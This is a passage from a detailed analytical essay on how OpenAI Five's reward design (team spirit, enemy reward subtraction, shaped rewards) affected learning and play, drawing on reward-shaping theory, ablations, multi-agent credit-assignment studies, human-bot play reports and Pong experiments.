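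Even an equilibrium at team spirit 1 would be an equilibrium in points, which need not be one in winning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are certain to leave an agent's best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state of the game a number called its potential, Φ, such as an estimate of how good the position is. At each step, the agent receives

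extra reward = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. When these rewards are added up over a match, with discounting, all the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential at the end is always zero, the total depends only on the starting position, so no way of playing can increase it. The extra reward tells the agent sooner whether it is making progress but does not change what it should aim for. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make an inferior policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to schemes that broke this rule.

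*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends the proofs to several agents learning together. In that setting, shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged but can still influence which equilibrium the agents reach. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves a version for games in which the players' interests conflict only partly, and each player can have its own potential.

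OpenAI Five's reward falls outside these guarantees, though Berner and colleagues do not explain why. One reason is that heroes never had to give back the points they earned for gold. Under a potential-based scheme, two wins from the same starting position would earn the same discounted total of shaped reward, even if the winners collected far more gold in one of them. Under OpenAI's scheme, the win with more gold could earn more. The time scaling also broke the rule, because a hero that lost health and fully recovered it a minute later got back about 5% fewer points than it had lost.

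Sharing and subtracting rewards did not cause the problem. If every hero's shaped reward had been potential-based, the blended rewards would have been too, with each hero's new potential a weighted sum of all ten original potentials, using the weights in the first table. At any fixed team spirit, the equilibria would then have been the same as in a game that rewarded only winning. Changing team spirit during training would have raised a further question, because the early proofs assumed that potentials stay fixed. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) set out to address that limitation.

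In that version, a hero that gave up 50 gold to make an enemy lose 100 would have lost the 0.06 points it gained by the end of the match, so the trade would have been worthwhile only if it made winning more likely. Under OpenAI's actual reward, the hero kept those points, so it had a reason to make the trade even when the trade didn't help its team win.

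## Training tests of team spirit and their limits

The reward formula determines which trades increase reward, but not how quickly a network learns to make them. OpenAI published one direct test of how team spirit affects learning, an ablation, which compares training runs that differ in a single setting.

### OpenAI's early-training comparison

Berner and colleagues trained agents from scratch at several levels of team spirit and compared how fast they improved. The runs used the normal Dota 2 environment but covered only about the first week of training, because full-size runs were too expensive to repeat. Each run used 64 graphics processors to compute updates, compared with 512 for Rerun, so each update drew on about 123,000 timesteps of play instead of 983,000.

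The team measured learning speed by counting how many versions of the network a run went through before it reached TrueSkill ratings of 100, 125, 150 and 175. They compared each count with that of a standard run, which had a team spirit of 0.3.

Below a TrueSkill rating of 125, the run at team spirit 0 learned fastest. The runs at 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and 0.5 was the fastest setting at ratings of 150 and 175. TrueSkill depends only on wins, so the early lead of the run at 0 was in winning games, not just in collecting gold. Heroes at team spirit 0 still had some common interest, since towers and victory rewarded all five at every setting.

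The comparison can't settle small differences. Even identical runs varied by about 2 TrueSkill points, and the team lacked the resources to run every experiment several times. A single bad run can therefore mislead. In a similar comparison of hero pools, a run with only five heroes lagged badly for its first 4,000 versions, which Berner and colleagues attributed to instability in that run rather than to the number of heroes. The ranking of 0.3 and 0.5 is therefore less certain than the case for raising team spirit above 0.

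A rating of 175 is also far below the 254 of the version that beat OG. Rerun had already reached 210 when OpenAI first raised its team spirit, so the ablation ended before the stage where high team spirit was supposed to help. Berner and colleagues hypothesize that a team spirit of 1.0 would be best later in training, because it optimizes the reward they cared about, but they report no experiment that tests this.

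OpenAI tested the effect of the time horizon by resuming training of an already skilled agent with several different horizons, and found that longer ones produced a stronger agent. A similar experiment, resuming from the same agent with team spirit at 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0, would have tested the hypothesis directly.

The small scale of the runs may also have favoured low team spirit. Averaging over eight times as many independent samples cuts the variance of an update to an eighth, so noise from shared rewards should have disrupted learning less in Rerun. If so, the best time to raise team spirit was earlier in Rerun than in the small runs. Yet OpenAI kept Rerun's team spirit at 0.3 until 210, although 0.5 was already ahead at 150 in the ablation. Berner and colleagues describe Rerun's schedule as far from optimized.

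### Why shared reward is noisy

Training makes an action more likely if the reward that follows exceeds the network's prediction and less likely if it falls short, whether or not the action caused the difference.

Suppose a hero wanders while a teammate elsewhere collects 300 more gold than predicted, worth 1.8 points. At team spirit 1, the wandering hero receives an unexpected 0.36 points, and wandering becomes more likely. If the teammate collects 300 less than predicted in the next game, the hero receives 0.36 points less than predicted for the same wandering. These errors cancel out over many games. But killing a creep earns about 0.4 points and adds only 0.08 to the final reward of the hero that killed it, so a teammate's luck easily hides the effect of a good action. At team spirit 0.3, killing the creep adds 0.304 to that hero's reward, and the teammate's extra 300 gold adds 0.108.

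The weights in the reward formula give a rough estimate of how much this matters at each setting. Assume that luck moves every hero's raw reward independently and by the same amount, and that an action changes the raw reward of just one hero. The number of times a hero must try the action before its effect stands out from the noise is then proportional to

[(1 − 0.8τ)² + 4(τ/5)² + 5(1/5)²] / w²

The top line adds up the noise from the hero itself, its four teammates and its five enemies. The weight w depends on whose reward the action changes: it is 1 − 0.8τ for the hero itself, τ/5 for a teammate and 1/5 for an enemy. In the table, 1 represents the number of trials needed by a hero whose reward depends on nobody else.

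| Team spirit | Learning to earn more itself | Learning to help a teammate earn | Learning to stop an enemy earning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | No number is enough | 30 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 220 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 60 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 3.3 | 17 | 11 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Raising team spirit from 0 to 0.5 lets a hero learn to help others, and the hero learns to earn reward for itself only about 40% more slowly. Raising team spirit from 0.5 to 1 makes learning to earn its own reward six times slower. This fits the ablation, in which heroes trained with a team spirit of 0 did best while learning the basics, and those trained with 0.5 did best soon afterwards.

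The last column is more relevant to what the reward encouraged. At team spirit 0.3, a hero needs about eleven times as many trials to learn to help a teammate as to learn to obstruct an enemy. OpenAI chose low team spirit to teach individual skill, but it would therefore also have taught heroes to obstruct enemies well before they learned to help teammates.

Without the noise from the enemy subtraction, the figure for learning to earn at team spirit 1 would be 5 instead of 10.

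Real matches are more complicated than this. Teammates who fight together share good and bad luck, the network can predict part of what they will earn, and saving a teammate often helps the rescuer too. The table is therefore better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

### What theory says about larger teams

Formal work supports the point that a shared reward carries less information. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, consider a team in which each agent has two actions, one worth 1 point and the other worth nothing. The learner sees only the team's average score and must work out the right action for each agent.

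With n agents, the average can take only n + 1 different values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)^m different records. The number of possible right answers is 2^n, which grows much faster, and too few trials cannot tell them apart. Bagnell and Ng prove that the learner needs at least

(0.32n + log(1/4)) / log(n + 1)

trials to come close to the best policy, which is roughly proportional to the number of agents. If the learner sees each agent's own reward, the number of trials need only grow with the logarithm of n, provided each agent directly affects only a few neighbours and the learner explores well enough. For a city with 100,000 traffic lights, they estimate that learning from total traffic flow alone could take on the order of 100,000 days.

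They also simulated a network of computers that crash at random and are more likely to crash if a neighbour has. Agents that learned from local rewards needed about the same number of examples at every network size tried, up to more than 100 agents, while with a global reward the number grew roughly in line with the size of the network. But the local learners were not guaranteed to reach the best result for the whole network. OpenAI faced the same trade-off when it chose between low and high team spirit.

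For a team of five, though, Bagnell and Ng's lower limit works out at less than one trial, so it puts no useful limit on Dota. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, analyse something closer to OpenAI's problem, the variance of the gradient itself. They compare a learner that evaluates each agent's action using the whole team's actions with one that averages over what the teammates might have done. The extra variance is at most

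(n − 1)(εB)² / (1 − γ²)

where ε is the largest difference one agent's choice can make to the expected reward, B limits how strongly an action's probability responds to a change in the network, and γ is the discount factor. This limit is proportional to the number of teammates, four in Dota, and to the square of how much each of them can change the result. It also rises with a longer time horizon, which OpenAI was introducing during the same run in which it raised team spirit.

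Most of this variance comes from teammates trying different actions. Kuba and colleagues show that a counterfactual baseline removes the dependence on team size. The baseline subtracts the reward the team could have expected if one agent had chosen differently while the others did the same. OpenAI Five used no such correction. It predicted each hero's reward from the state of the game, so it could not separate a hero's contribution from the effects of its teammates' actions at that moment.

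### Shared reward in language-model teams

Recent work on teams of language models suggests that shared credit does make learning harder, but that well-prepared agents and large training batches can keep the problem tolerable. *COSAC* tested shared credit in an artificial task in which agents act in turn and receive one team reward. With two agents, giving everyone the same credit worked slightly better than estimating individual contributions. Its regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward during learning, was 0.116, against 0.125 for the individual estimates. With four agents the methods were almost level, and with ten the individual estimates had the lower regret, 0.102 against 0.125. A team of five is near the size at which individual estimates begin to do better.

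The same study trained four language models to write programs together as planner, implementer, reviewer and finalizer. Individual credit cut regret by 61%, but one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the improvement in the average learning score. In 22 of 30 matched runs, both methods reached the same final reward. Here individual credit mostly made learning faster, which is also what OpenAI hoped to gain from low team spirit.

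In a third test, four models answered science questions, and the researchers varied how much the team's reward depended on each model being right versus all four agreeing on the right answer. The advantage of individual credit was about three times as large when the reward depended entirely on agreement. Coordination may therefore be the hardest thing to learn from a shared reward, even though it is the reason for sharing the reward.

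In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organizations of up to nine language-model agents with one score for the whole organization, so every agent received the same credit, whatever it had contributed. Average results on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which proximal policy optimization, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, did as well on team reward alone as methods designed to assign individual credit.

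*s³* (2026) uses a similar approach. Eight separate teams attempt each problem, and every member of a team receives the same score, based on how far its team's reward lies above or below the average of the eight:

score = (team reward − average reward) / spread of rewards

Comparing good and bad teams on the same problem removes the effect of the problem's difficulty. Over enough attempts, it also cancels out any behavior that is equally common in both. But within a single successful team, an idle member still gets the same credit as the one that solved the problem.

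Zarov and colleagues could tolerate this noise better than OpenAI could at the start of its runs, because their agents were already competent language models, whereas OpenAI Five's heroes began by walking around aimlessly. They also compared 16 attempts at each task and increased the batch size during training. They report no matching run with individual credit, so their result shows that shared credit can work, but not that it is best.

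Another concern is that agents rewarded as a group will stop contributing. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* warns that a shared final reward can encourage this free-riding, and finds that crediting agents individually often helps, though the gains vary between models and datasets. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that at least one method built on shared reward does not directly address free-riding. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) also found agents that contributed little, but traced this to the mathematical form of the training objective, so shared reward is not the only possible cause.

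In OpenAI Five, team spirit gave heroes no incentive to free-ride. People free-ride when they bear the burden of their effort alone but share the benefit. A team spirit of 1 splits both among the five heroes. A hero that dies in a fight bears a fifth of the penalty and gets a fifth of the gold the fight brings in. Idleness that hurts the team also lowers the idle hero's reward. The heroes could still have been slow to learn this, because the loss was small compared with the noise.

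### Rerun's victory at team spirit 0.8

At a team spirit of 0.8, Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which had beaten OG. A fully shared reward was therefore not necessary to surpass that program. The margin is far too large to be ordinary variation between identical runs.

Rerun's win does not show that a team spirit of 0.8 is better than 1.0, because the two runs differed in many other ways. Rerun trained in the final version of the environment from the start. The original went through more than twenty "surgeries", in which engineers transferred a trained network to a changed game or a larger design. Berner and colleagues conclude that the original levelled off at a lower skill than a run trained from scratch. Rerun also had a shorter time horizon, 360 seconds instead of 840, and a higher final learning rate. It used about a fifth as much computation for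 its updates, so extra computation does not explain the win.

The most informative part of Rerun is the week after OpenAI started to raise team spirit, from day 13 to day 20. Team spirit was the only one of the four scheduled settings to change that week, and TrueSkill rose from 210 to 232. Sharing more of the reward at that stage did not stop the policy from improving. But the policy had already been improving before the change, and OpenAI had no parallel run that stayed at 0.3 for comparison.

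Berner and colleagues expected Rerun to get better still if they completed the planned changes, including the move to 1.0.

### The leftover team spirit input

OpenAI at first varied team spirit at random from game to game, but it dropped this scheme and published no measurements to explain why. If the engineers had kept it, they could have compared how a single network behaved at four levels of selfishness, without training four separate agents.

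The 128 parameters left over from this experiment no longer carried any information. Once the engineers fixed the team spirit input, these parameters supplied the same numbers in every situation, so they only contributed a constant to the next layer. The network could have produced the same behaviour without them by adjusting its existing constants.

Setting the parameters to zero made the policy stronger. The engineers also tried changing them in random directions, but the policy got worse each time. Berner and colleagues do not know why only moving them toward zero helped.

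The episode is weak evidence about whether heroes should share rewards, because it did not change team spirit itself. It is better evidence that the shaped reward was an imperfect guide to winning even after long training, since that reward barely changed when the policy improved. However, the improvement was small. The altered network's 55% win rate is a gain of only a little over one point on the TrueSkill scale.

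### Divine Rapier

A powerful item called Divine Rapier caused a more serious problem in Rerun. Most items stay with a hero when it dies, but Divine Rapier falls to the ground, where a teammate or an enemy can pick it up. As Rerun's heroes began to use it, their reward and TrueSkill fell. When OpenAI repeated the experiment without the item, TrueSkill kept improving.

The original run did not have this problem. Berner and colleagues suggest this was because OpenAI added the item to that run only after team spirit had reached 1. They think an item that can change hands may have made rewards too variable for Rerun's network to learn to predict reliably.

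The reward formula shows how team spirit could have caused the difference. Suppose whoever holds the item will earn an extra 10 raw points. If a hero loses it to a teammate, the hero's expected final reward falls by 7 points at team spirit 0.3, by 2 at 0.8, and not at all at 1. If an enemy takes it, the hero's expected final reward falls by 9.6, 5.6 and 4 points respectively. Full sharing would therefore remove the uncertainty in a hero's reward that comes from not knowing which teammate will end up with the item, but only part of the uncertainty that comes from the risk of losing it to the enemy.

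If this explanation is right, sharing can make a hero's reward more or less noisy. It adds noise from teammates' luck, but reduces noise when chance decides which hero gets the reward. Early in training, low team spirit could therefore make some skills easier to learn and others harder.

OpenAI did not test the explanation by training with Divine Rapier at different levels of team spirit. The original run had also been training for five months when OpenAI added the item, so its heroes may have been skilled enough to cope. Berner and colleagues present the role of team spirit as a hypothesis, which is as much as the evidence supports.

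### Rewarding only victory

Another OpenAI run rewarded only the result of the match and still learned to beat the scripted bot. Its reward was completely shared, because all five heroes win or lose together. It was also zero-sum without subtracting the other team's reward, so a truce could not benefit both teams.

This policy learned to coordinate fights, so coordination in Dota does not require a designer to reward helpful acts along the way, or to start with individual rewards and blend them gradually. Opposition between the teams also does not require a reward that penalizes each hero when an enemy collects gold.

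The run's slow learning does not show the effect of sharing alone, though. The run had far fewer rewards, a fully shared reward and a much longer horizon than the standard run, and any of these could have slowed it down. The one-against-one bot that OpenAI trained on wins alone had no teammates and still learned about ten times more slowly, so rare rewards alone can greatly slow learning.

### The missing test of enemy subtraction

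OpenAI's paper reports no run that kept the usual shaped reward but removed the enemy subtraction. It tests team spirit, batch size, the age of the training data, how often that data was reused, the bonus for varied actions, lane assignments, the number of heroes and the time horizon. The 2018 post that introduced the subtraction explains its purpose but doesn't report a test of it either. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they set many details, including some large ones, for historical reasons or after preliminary work without full ablations.

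The largest gap in the training evidence is that OpenAI reported no test of training without subtracting the opposing team's rewards from each hero's own. Without that subtraction, heroes might have settled into the truces that OpenAI wanted to prevent, or they might have played much as they did. They might also have learned faster at first, because their rewards would no longer have depended on the luck of five opponents. OpenAI's results are compatible with all of these outcomes.

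A useful experiment would train four otherwise identical kinds of agent, with high or low team spirit and with or without the subtraction. TrueSkill would show which kind wins most. Researchers would also have to record how often heroes give up gold to stop an enemy from collecting it, to see whether the subtraction makes them more willing to accept losses to harm opponents. All four combinations are needed because the formula predicts that the effect of each setting depends on the other. At the start of a match, giving up 50 gold to deny an enemy 100 increases the hero's reward only if the subtraction is in place and team spirit is above 0.75. OpenAI's ablation varied only team spirit, and its published results stop at a stage of training when Rerun's team spirit was still 0.3.

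## How OpenAI Five played against and alongside people

OpenAI never compared how heroes behaved with and without its two reward adjustments, team spirit and zero-sum reward, but people who watched OpenAI Five or played with it described stolen kills, abandoned lanes, a long chase and a bot that died helping a human teammate. Team spirit, zero-sum reward or simply good Dota can produce behaviour like this, and the same action often fits all three explanations.

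### Stolen kills and selfless players

Gershgorn's *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team* (2018), a Quartz article, reports that the bots learned to steal kills from each other while OpenAI rewarded each one for its own results. A hero steals a kill by landing the final blow on an enemy that a teammate has almost killed. As OpenAI raised team spirit, the bots began to attack as a team.

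This change fits the reward formula. Suppose a kill is worth 1.8 points to whichever hero lands the final blow. A hero that takes the kill from a teammate gains 1.8 points at team spirit 0, 0.36 at 0.8 and nothing at 1. Kill stealing is the easiest of the reported behaviours to attribute to selfish reward, but human teams often want a kill to go to the hero that can best use the gold, so a stolen kill sometimes helps the team.

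OpenAI raised team spirit over the course of training. The Verge mistakenly reported in June 2018 that it increased during each match, so that the bots started out selfish and later turned to shared goals. Any such shift that spectators saw was the normal course of a Dota match, in which heroes collect gold separately at first and fight together later.

The professional commentator Blitz found the bots' teamwork overwhelming. OpenAI quoted him as saying, "It feels like five selfless players that know a good general strategy." Blitz had played against the system on a team of strong players who had never played together, so any well-drilled team would have looked selfless by comparison. He also rated the bots only about average at landing the killing blow on creeps, so better gold collection does not explain their wins.

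OpenAI Five's coordination does not by itself show selflessness, because five copies of one network, with almost the same view of the game, will tend to pick the same target at the same moment, whatever their reward. The June 2018 version also reacted in about 80 milliseconds, faster than any human team could.

### Sacrificed lanes and shared gold

Each Dota team has a safe lane, where its heroes can collect gold with less risk of attack. OpenAI noticed that the bots repeatedly gave up their own safe lane to control the enemy's. Chan told The Register that the system had learned this strategy through self-play.

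Professional teams had adopted this tactic a few years earlier because it moves the fighting to the side of the map that the enemy finds harder to defend. Blitz said he had played for eight years before Team Liquid taught it to him. The combined reward also seems to favour this kind of trade, in which a team accepts a loss to impose one on its opponents. But professionals gain nothing from an opponent's lost gold unless it helps them win, so the tactic's usefulness for winning is enough to explain it.

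Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told The Verge that the bots had "no ego" and would sacrifice a lane or abandon a hero for the greater good. But abandoning a hero is weak evidence of team spirit. Suppose four heroes destroy a first-tier tower while the enemy kills the fifth. Counting only the tower, the death and the 1.8-point kill, the rewards at the start of a match would be as follows.

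| Team spirit | Each of the four attackers | The abandoned hero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.89 | −1.11 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 1.29 |

Selfish attackers would have even more reason to leave their teammate behind, because its death would not reduce their own reward. Team spirit matters more for the abandoned hero, which has a reason to stay and distract the enemy when team spirit is 1.

How the bots divided gold is just as hard to interpret. Most human teams give some heroes priority for gold over others, called supports. OpenAI reported in June 2018 that its bots gave supports a lot of gold and experience early on, which let the team reach full strength sooner and win fights before its opponents were ready. Berner and colleagues write that later versions began to concentrate resources on their strongest heroes, as people do.

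The statistics site Dotabuff analysed the two games against OG and found gold and experience spread much more evenly than in human teams. The gap between rich and poor heroes widened as the games went on but stayed smaller than human teams usually allow. This is compatible with the account by Berner and colleagues, who compared the bots with earlier versions rather than with people.

Selfish heroes could also split gold evenly if each took whatever it could reach, so an even split doesn't prove that the heroes were generous. At team spirit 1, a hero receives the same reward for 100 gold whichever teammate collects it, so the formula gives heroes no direct reason to share or to hoard. The split then depends on what helps the team later. According to Dotabuff, the bots split gold evenly because having five strong heroes gave them more chances to attack. As soon as any hero reached level 3,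 it began looking for a lane where it could help ambush an enemy. One reader objected that this worked only because the small hero pool left out heroes that can hold off a constant group attack.

Dotabuff also noticed that from about level 9, dead heroes almost always paid gold to return to the game at once, which is called a buyback. They did this even when they had nothing more urgent to do than collect gold. OpenAI's rewards made buybacks attractive, because a hero lost no points for spending gold and could earn more while alive. The buybacks therefore may not show dedication to the team, even though a returning hero spends its own gold to be available for the next fight. Berner and colleagues say that the shaped reward probably influenced the bots' style of play.

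### Group fights and the chase against OG

Early versions of OpenAI Five prioritized large group fights over collecting resources. According to Berner and colleagues, they often won in under 20 minutes if they took an early lead. If the enemy avoided them, they fell behind and could not recover, and these losses often took more than 45 minutes.

This habit lost games, which makes it the nearest thing in the record to aggression beyond what winning required. Enemy subtraction may have encouraged it by adding the victim's losses to the killer's reward. But kills also brought immediate gold and experience, and a policy that has not yet learned to plan far ahead will favour rewards it can get quickly. The habit weakened with training. Later versions pressed their attacks when well ahead but avoided fights and collected resources when behind, whereas a policy that favoured harming enemies over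 winning would have kept fighting.

In the first game against OG, for example, all five of OpenAI Five's heroes were attacking a second-tier tower in the middle lane. Just before it fell, a few of OG's heroes arrived to defend it, and most of the attackers chased them a fair distance from the tower.

Berner and colleagues could track this change of course in the network's internal state. They had trained small additional networks to predict, from each hero's running memory of the game, whether that hero would soon help destroy a given building. When the chase began, the predicted probability dropped for the heroes that joined it.

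OpenAI Five probably gave up very little by leaving a nearly destroyed tower to chase its defenders, though the move might look vindictive. All five heroes earned the reward for a tower wherever they were when it fell, and they had already earned most of it by damaging the tower. Driving off the defenders also kept them from saving it. In the same game, OG's heroes chased two of OpenAI Five's heroes away from another tower, and OpenAI Five's creeps destroyed it half a minute later without those heroes.

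A chase would be better evidence of hostility if it made the team less likely to win. OpenAI could have checked whether heroes regularly began chases that lowered their chance of winning, because it had trained a network to estimate that chance throughout a match. Berner and colleagues published the estimates for the whole game but did not use them to judge the chase.

The developers could not simply look up why a bot did something. In an April 2019 Reddit Q&A hosted by OpenAI team member nadipity, a player asked why the bots sometimes placed four wards on the same spot. Wards are items that reveal part of the map, so placing more than one in the same spot is useless. The team suspected that the bots were clearing space in their inventories for better items.

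### Playing beside people

On the day OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI demonstrated a cooperative mode in which people and bots played on the same team. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, well-known figures from the Dota community teamed up with three bots, leaving two places per team for people.

One of them was the commentator Jorien van der Heijden, known as Sheever. She said afterwards that it "felt nice" and that a bot playing the hero Viper had given its life for her. She imagined that the bot had assumed she knew what she was doing, which she admitted she did not, and said human teammates rarely showed that much faith in her. Other testers told OpenAI that they felt supported by the bots and learned from playing with them.

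OpenAI had not trained the system to play alongside people. In training, older versions of the network appeared only as opponents, so it met unfamiliar enemies but never an unfamiliar teammate. OpenAI had considered holding a cooperative match at The International in 2018 but assumed that the system would need special training first. An earlier sign that it would not came in June 2018, when Brockman told The Verge that a person had taken one bot's place for fun and felt very well supported by the other four.

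The bots could treat a person as a teammate because the network received a value for each visible unit showing whether that unit was on its own team. Berner and colleagues' list of inputs has no entry for who or what controls a hero, so in the network's input, a human teammate's hero looked like any other allied hero, except in how it moved and fought.

OpenAI Five treated players as allies or opponents according to the game's team assignments, not how closely they resembled it. In most training games, its opponents ran the same parameters as it did, and it learned to kill them. In cooperative mode, it supported human teammates who played quite differently from it.

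For the same reason, the network's help in cooperative mode is not evidence of goodwill towards people in general. In the public games that OpenAI held the weekend after the OG match, the same frozen version of the network attacked people in competitive mode because they were labelled as opponents, and helped them in cooperative mode because they were labelled as teammates.

Sheever's story can also be read less favorably, as a bot's mistake about its partner. Berner and colleagues noticed that OpenAI Five often attacked with badly injured heroes when a human player would have retreated, and that it seemed to judge these risks very well. Its teammates in training judged them the same way. The bot that joined Sheever's fight may have acted as though she would play like another copy of the network, and it died when she did not. Sheever's own account is close to this reading. The bot could still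 have been acting on a habit of helping teammates that team spirit had encouraged.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) use two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* to explain why such mistakes are likely. In the competitive game, the program expects its opponent to play perfectly and picks the move that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 if the human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the program expects its partner to play perfectly and picks the move that should earn them both 8 points, but they get 1 if the human partner makes a mistake. Self-play can therefore prepare a program to compete against people without preparing it to work with them.

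Carroll and colleagues accept that mixed teams of people and bots did well at Dota, but suggest that this may have come from the bots' individual ability rather than from coordination with people. Three excellent players can win a match for two weak ones without adapting to them.

To test coordination itself, researchers built a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two players share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. Both receive 20 points for each soup. Programs trained through self-play did extremely well with copies of themselves but much worse with a program that imitated human play. Programs that had trained with a separate imitation of human play did better with this partner. They also did better with real people in most kitchens, though the difference was smaller.

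The reward in this experiment was fully shared, as it was for OpenAI Five at team spirit 1, and there was no enemy. Sharing the reward gave the partners the same goal, but it did not teach the program what a human partner would do. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues likewise describe self-play programs as too closely fitted to their training partners.

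Overcooked may be a harsher test of coordination than Dota, because its kitchens are so cramped that one badly timed step can block both players. Dota heroes have more room and can often contribute alone. The experiment is therefore a good reason to doubt that OpenAI Five coordinated well with people, but not proof that it coordinated badly.

The praise from Sheever and the testers shows that people enjoyed playing with the bots, but not that team spirit was the reason. Testing that directly would have been fairly simple. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) describes a study in which 40 people each played six rounds of Overcooked, with a different type of program as their partner in each round, in random order. OpenAI could have run the same kind of study with bots trained at different levels of team spirit and asked people which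 ones they found most helpful.

### The public Arena

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play with and against the system in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. Berner and colleagues report that it played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Its 42 losses came against 29 teams.

OpenAI counted a game as a win if the human team abandoned it, and 3,140 of the 7,215 wins were abandoned games. People often quit when they were losing, and some left after the teams had chosen their heroes but before play began. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five had 4,075 wins and 42 losses, a win rate of 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* also gives the 4,075 figure and reports that the first human victory came after 459 games.

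One team won ten games against OpenAI Five. ONE Esports attributes the team's success to split-pushing, in which players attack in separate lanes instead of meeting the enemy in one large fight. The network did not learn during the event, so a team that found a weakness could keep exploiting it. The strategy's success suggests that OpenAI Five still relied too heavily on group fights, perhaps because it had trained only against opponents with the same habit. But these losses are a small part of its record, and a preference for group fights is as much a sign of teamwork as of aggression.

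People also played 35,466 cooperative games in the Arena, nearly five for every competitive game, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). WIN.gg reports that 18,689 people tried the mode. It was popular, but these figures don't measure whether the bots adapted to their partners or whether mixed teams played well. During the event, OpenAI's developers said on Reddit that they had not fully researched how the bots behaved in cooperative mode and that they planned to publish an analysis that included it. Berner and colleagues' later account of the Arena covers only the competitive games.

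### Looking for hostility in a zero-sum game

Because only one side can win, a team in Dota has almost no opportunity to be kind to its opponents. A program rewarded only for winning would usually make the same moves as one also rewarded for its opponents' losses.

They might differ once victory was certain. Suppose that half an hour into a match, the winning team could either destroy the enemy's Ancient immediately or first hunt down another enemy hero. A program rewarded only for winning would have no reason to wait. At team spirit 1, and with the long time horizon that OpenAI eventually used, the kill described earlier would add about 0.2 points to the reward of each hero on the winning team, while each minute of delay would subtract a little under 0.5. Hunting first would therefore earn more reward if it took less than about 25 seconds. Without enemy subtraction, the limit would be about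 10 seconds.

OpenAI published replays of the games against OG, so anyone can look for detours like this. Two games are unlikely to contain many, though, and a delay of a few seconds could also come from caution or clumsiness. A convincing test would need many more games and the missing comparison with bots trained without the subtraction.

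## Experiments and later systems that vary sharing and opposition

OpenAI never published a run without enemy subtraction. Other researchers have varied how much agents share with partners or gain from opponents' losses, mostly in much simpler games. Nearly all of these experiments date from 2015 to 2022, and their agents were small by today's standards. The experiments are useful because researchers could change one reward weight, retrain the agents and measure how their behavior changed.

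### Pong with and without enemy subtraction

The experiment closest to the missing test used Pong, the Atari game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two agents against each other, each with its own network. The agent that missed the ball always lost a point. The researchers varied only the scorer's reward, in nine settings from +1, as in ordinary Pong, to −1, where both agents lost a point whenever either missed.

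Changing the scorer's reward is the same as changing the strength of enemy subtraction. If an agent's raw reward is −1 for missing the ball and 0 otherwise, then

final reward = own raw reward − s × opponent's raw reward

where s is the scorer's reward. At 1, the formula subtracts the opponent's reward in full, as OpenAI did. At 0, each agent's reward depends only on its own misses. At −1, the two agents share every loss.

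Tampuu and colleagues trained each pair for 12.5 million time steps and then recorded ten games.

| Scorer's reward | Hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
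| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

The last column matters most for OpenAI's reasoning. After each point, the agent that scored has to press a button to put the ball back in play. Because the agents took a few random actions, one that never chose to press the button would still press it by accident after roughly 400 frames. So when the scorer's reward was 0 or less, the agents no longer chose to serve, because playing on could only lower their reward.

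This is a simple version of the truce that OpenAI wanted to prevent, since both agents avoid losses while the ball stays out of play. Subtracting the opponent's reward ended the truce, and even a quarter-strength subtraction cut the wait by about a third. But a single Pong player can impose this truce by refusing to serve, whereas a truce in Dota would need both teams to hold back.

In theory, full subtraction should leave two equal players with little reason to serve, because each can expect to lose as many points as it wins. Tampuu and colleagues found that both agents predicted a future reward of about 0.5 in most situations, when the correct value was about 0, and that these predictions rose slightly after a serve. The agents may therefore have kept playing partly because their learning method has a known bias toward overestimating future reward.

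The experiment shows little sign that subtraction made the agents more hostile. Angled shots that bounce off the walls are a rough measure of attempts to make the opponent miss. Agents that gained nothing from an opponent's miss averaged 0.78 wall bounces per shot, and agents that gained a full point averaged 0.87, with no steady trend in between. Behavior changed clearly only when the scorer's reward fell below 0, so that a miss penalized both agents. At −1, the agents sometimes both moved to the top edge of the screen and passed the ball straight across for a very long time.

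Experiments in Pong can't show whether subtracting the opponent's reward encourages spite, because a player can't sacrifice anything of its own to hurt its opponent. Players also have no teammates.

### A truce and an arms race

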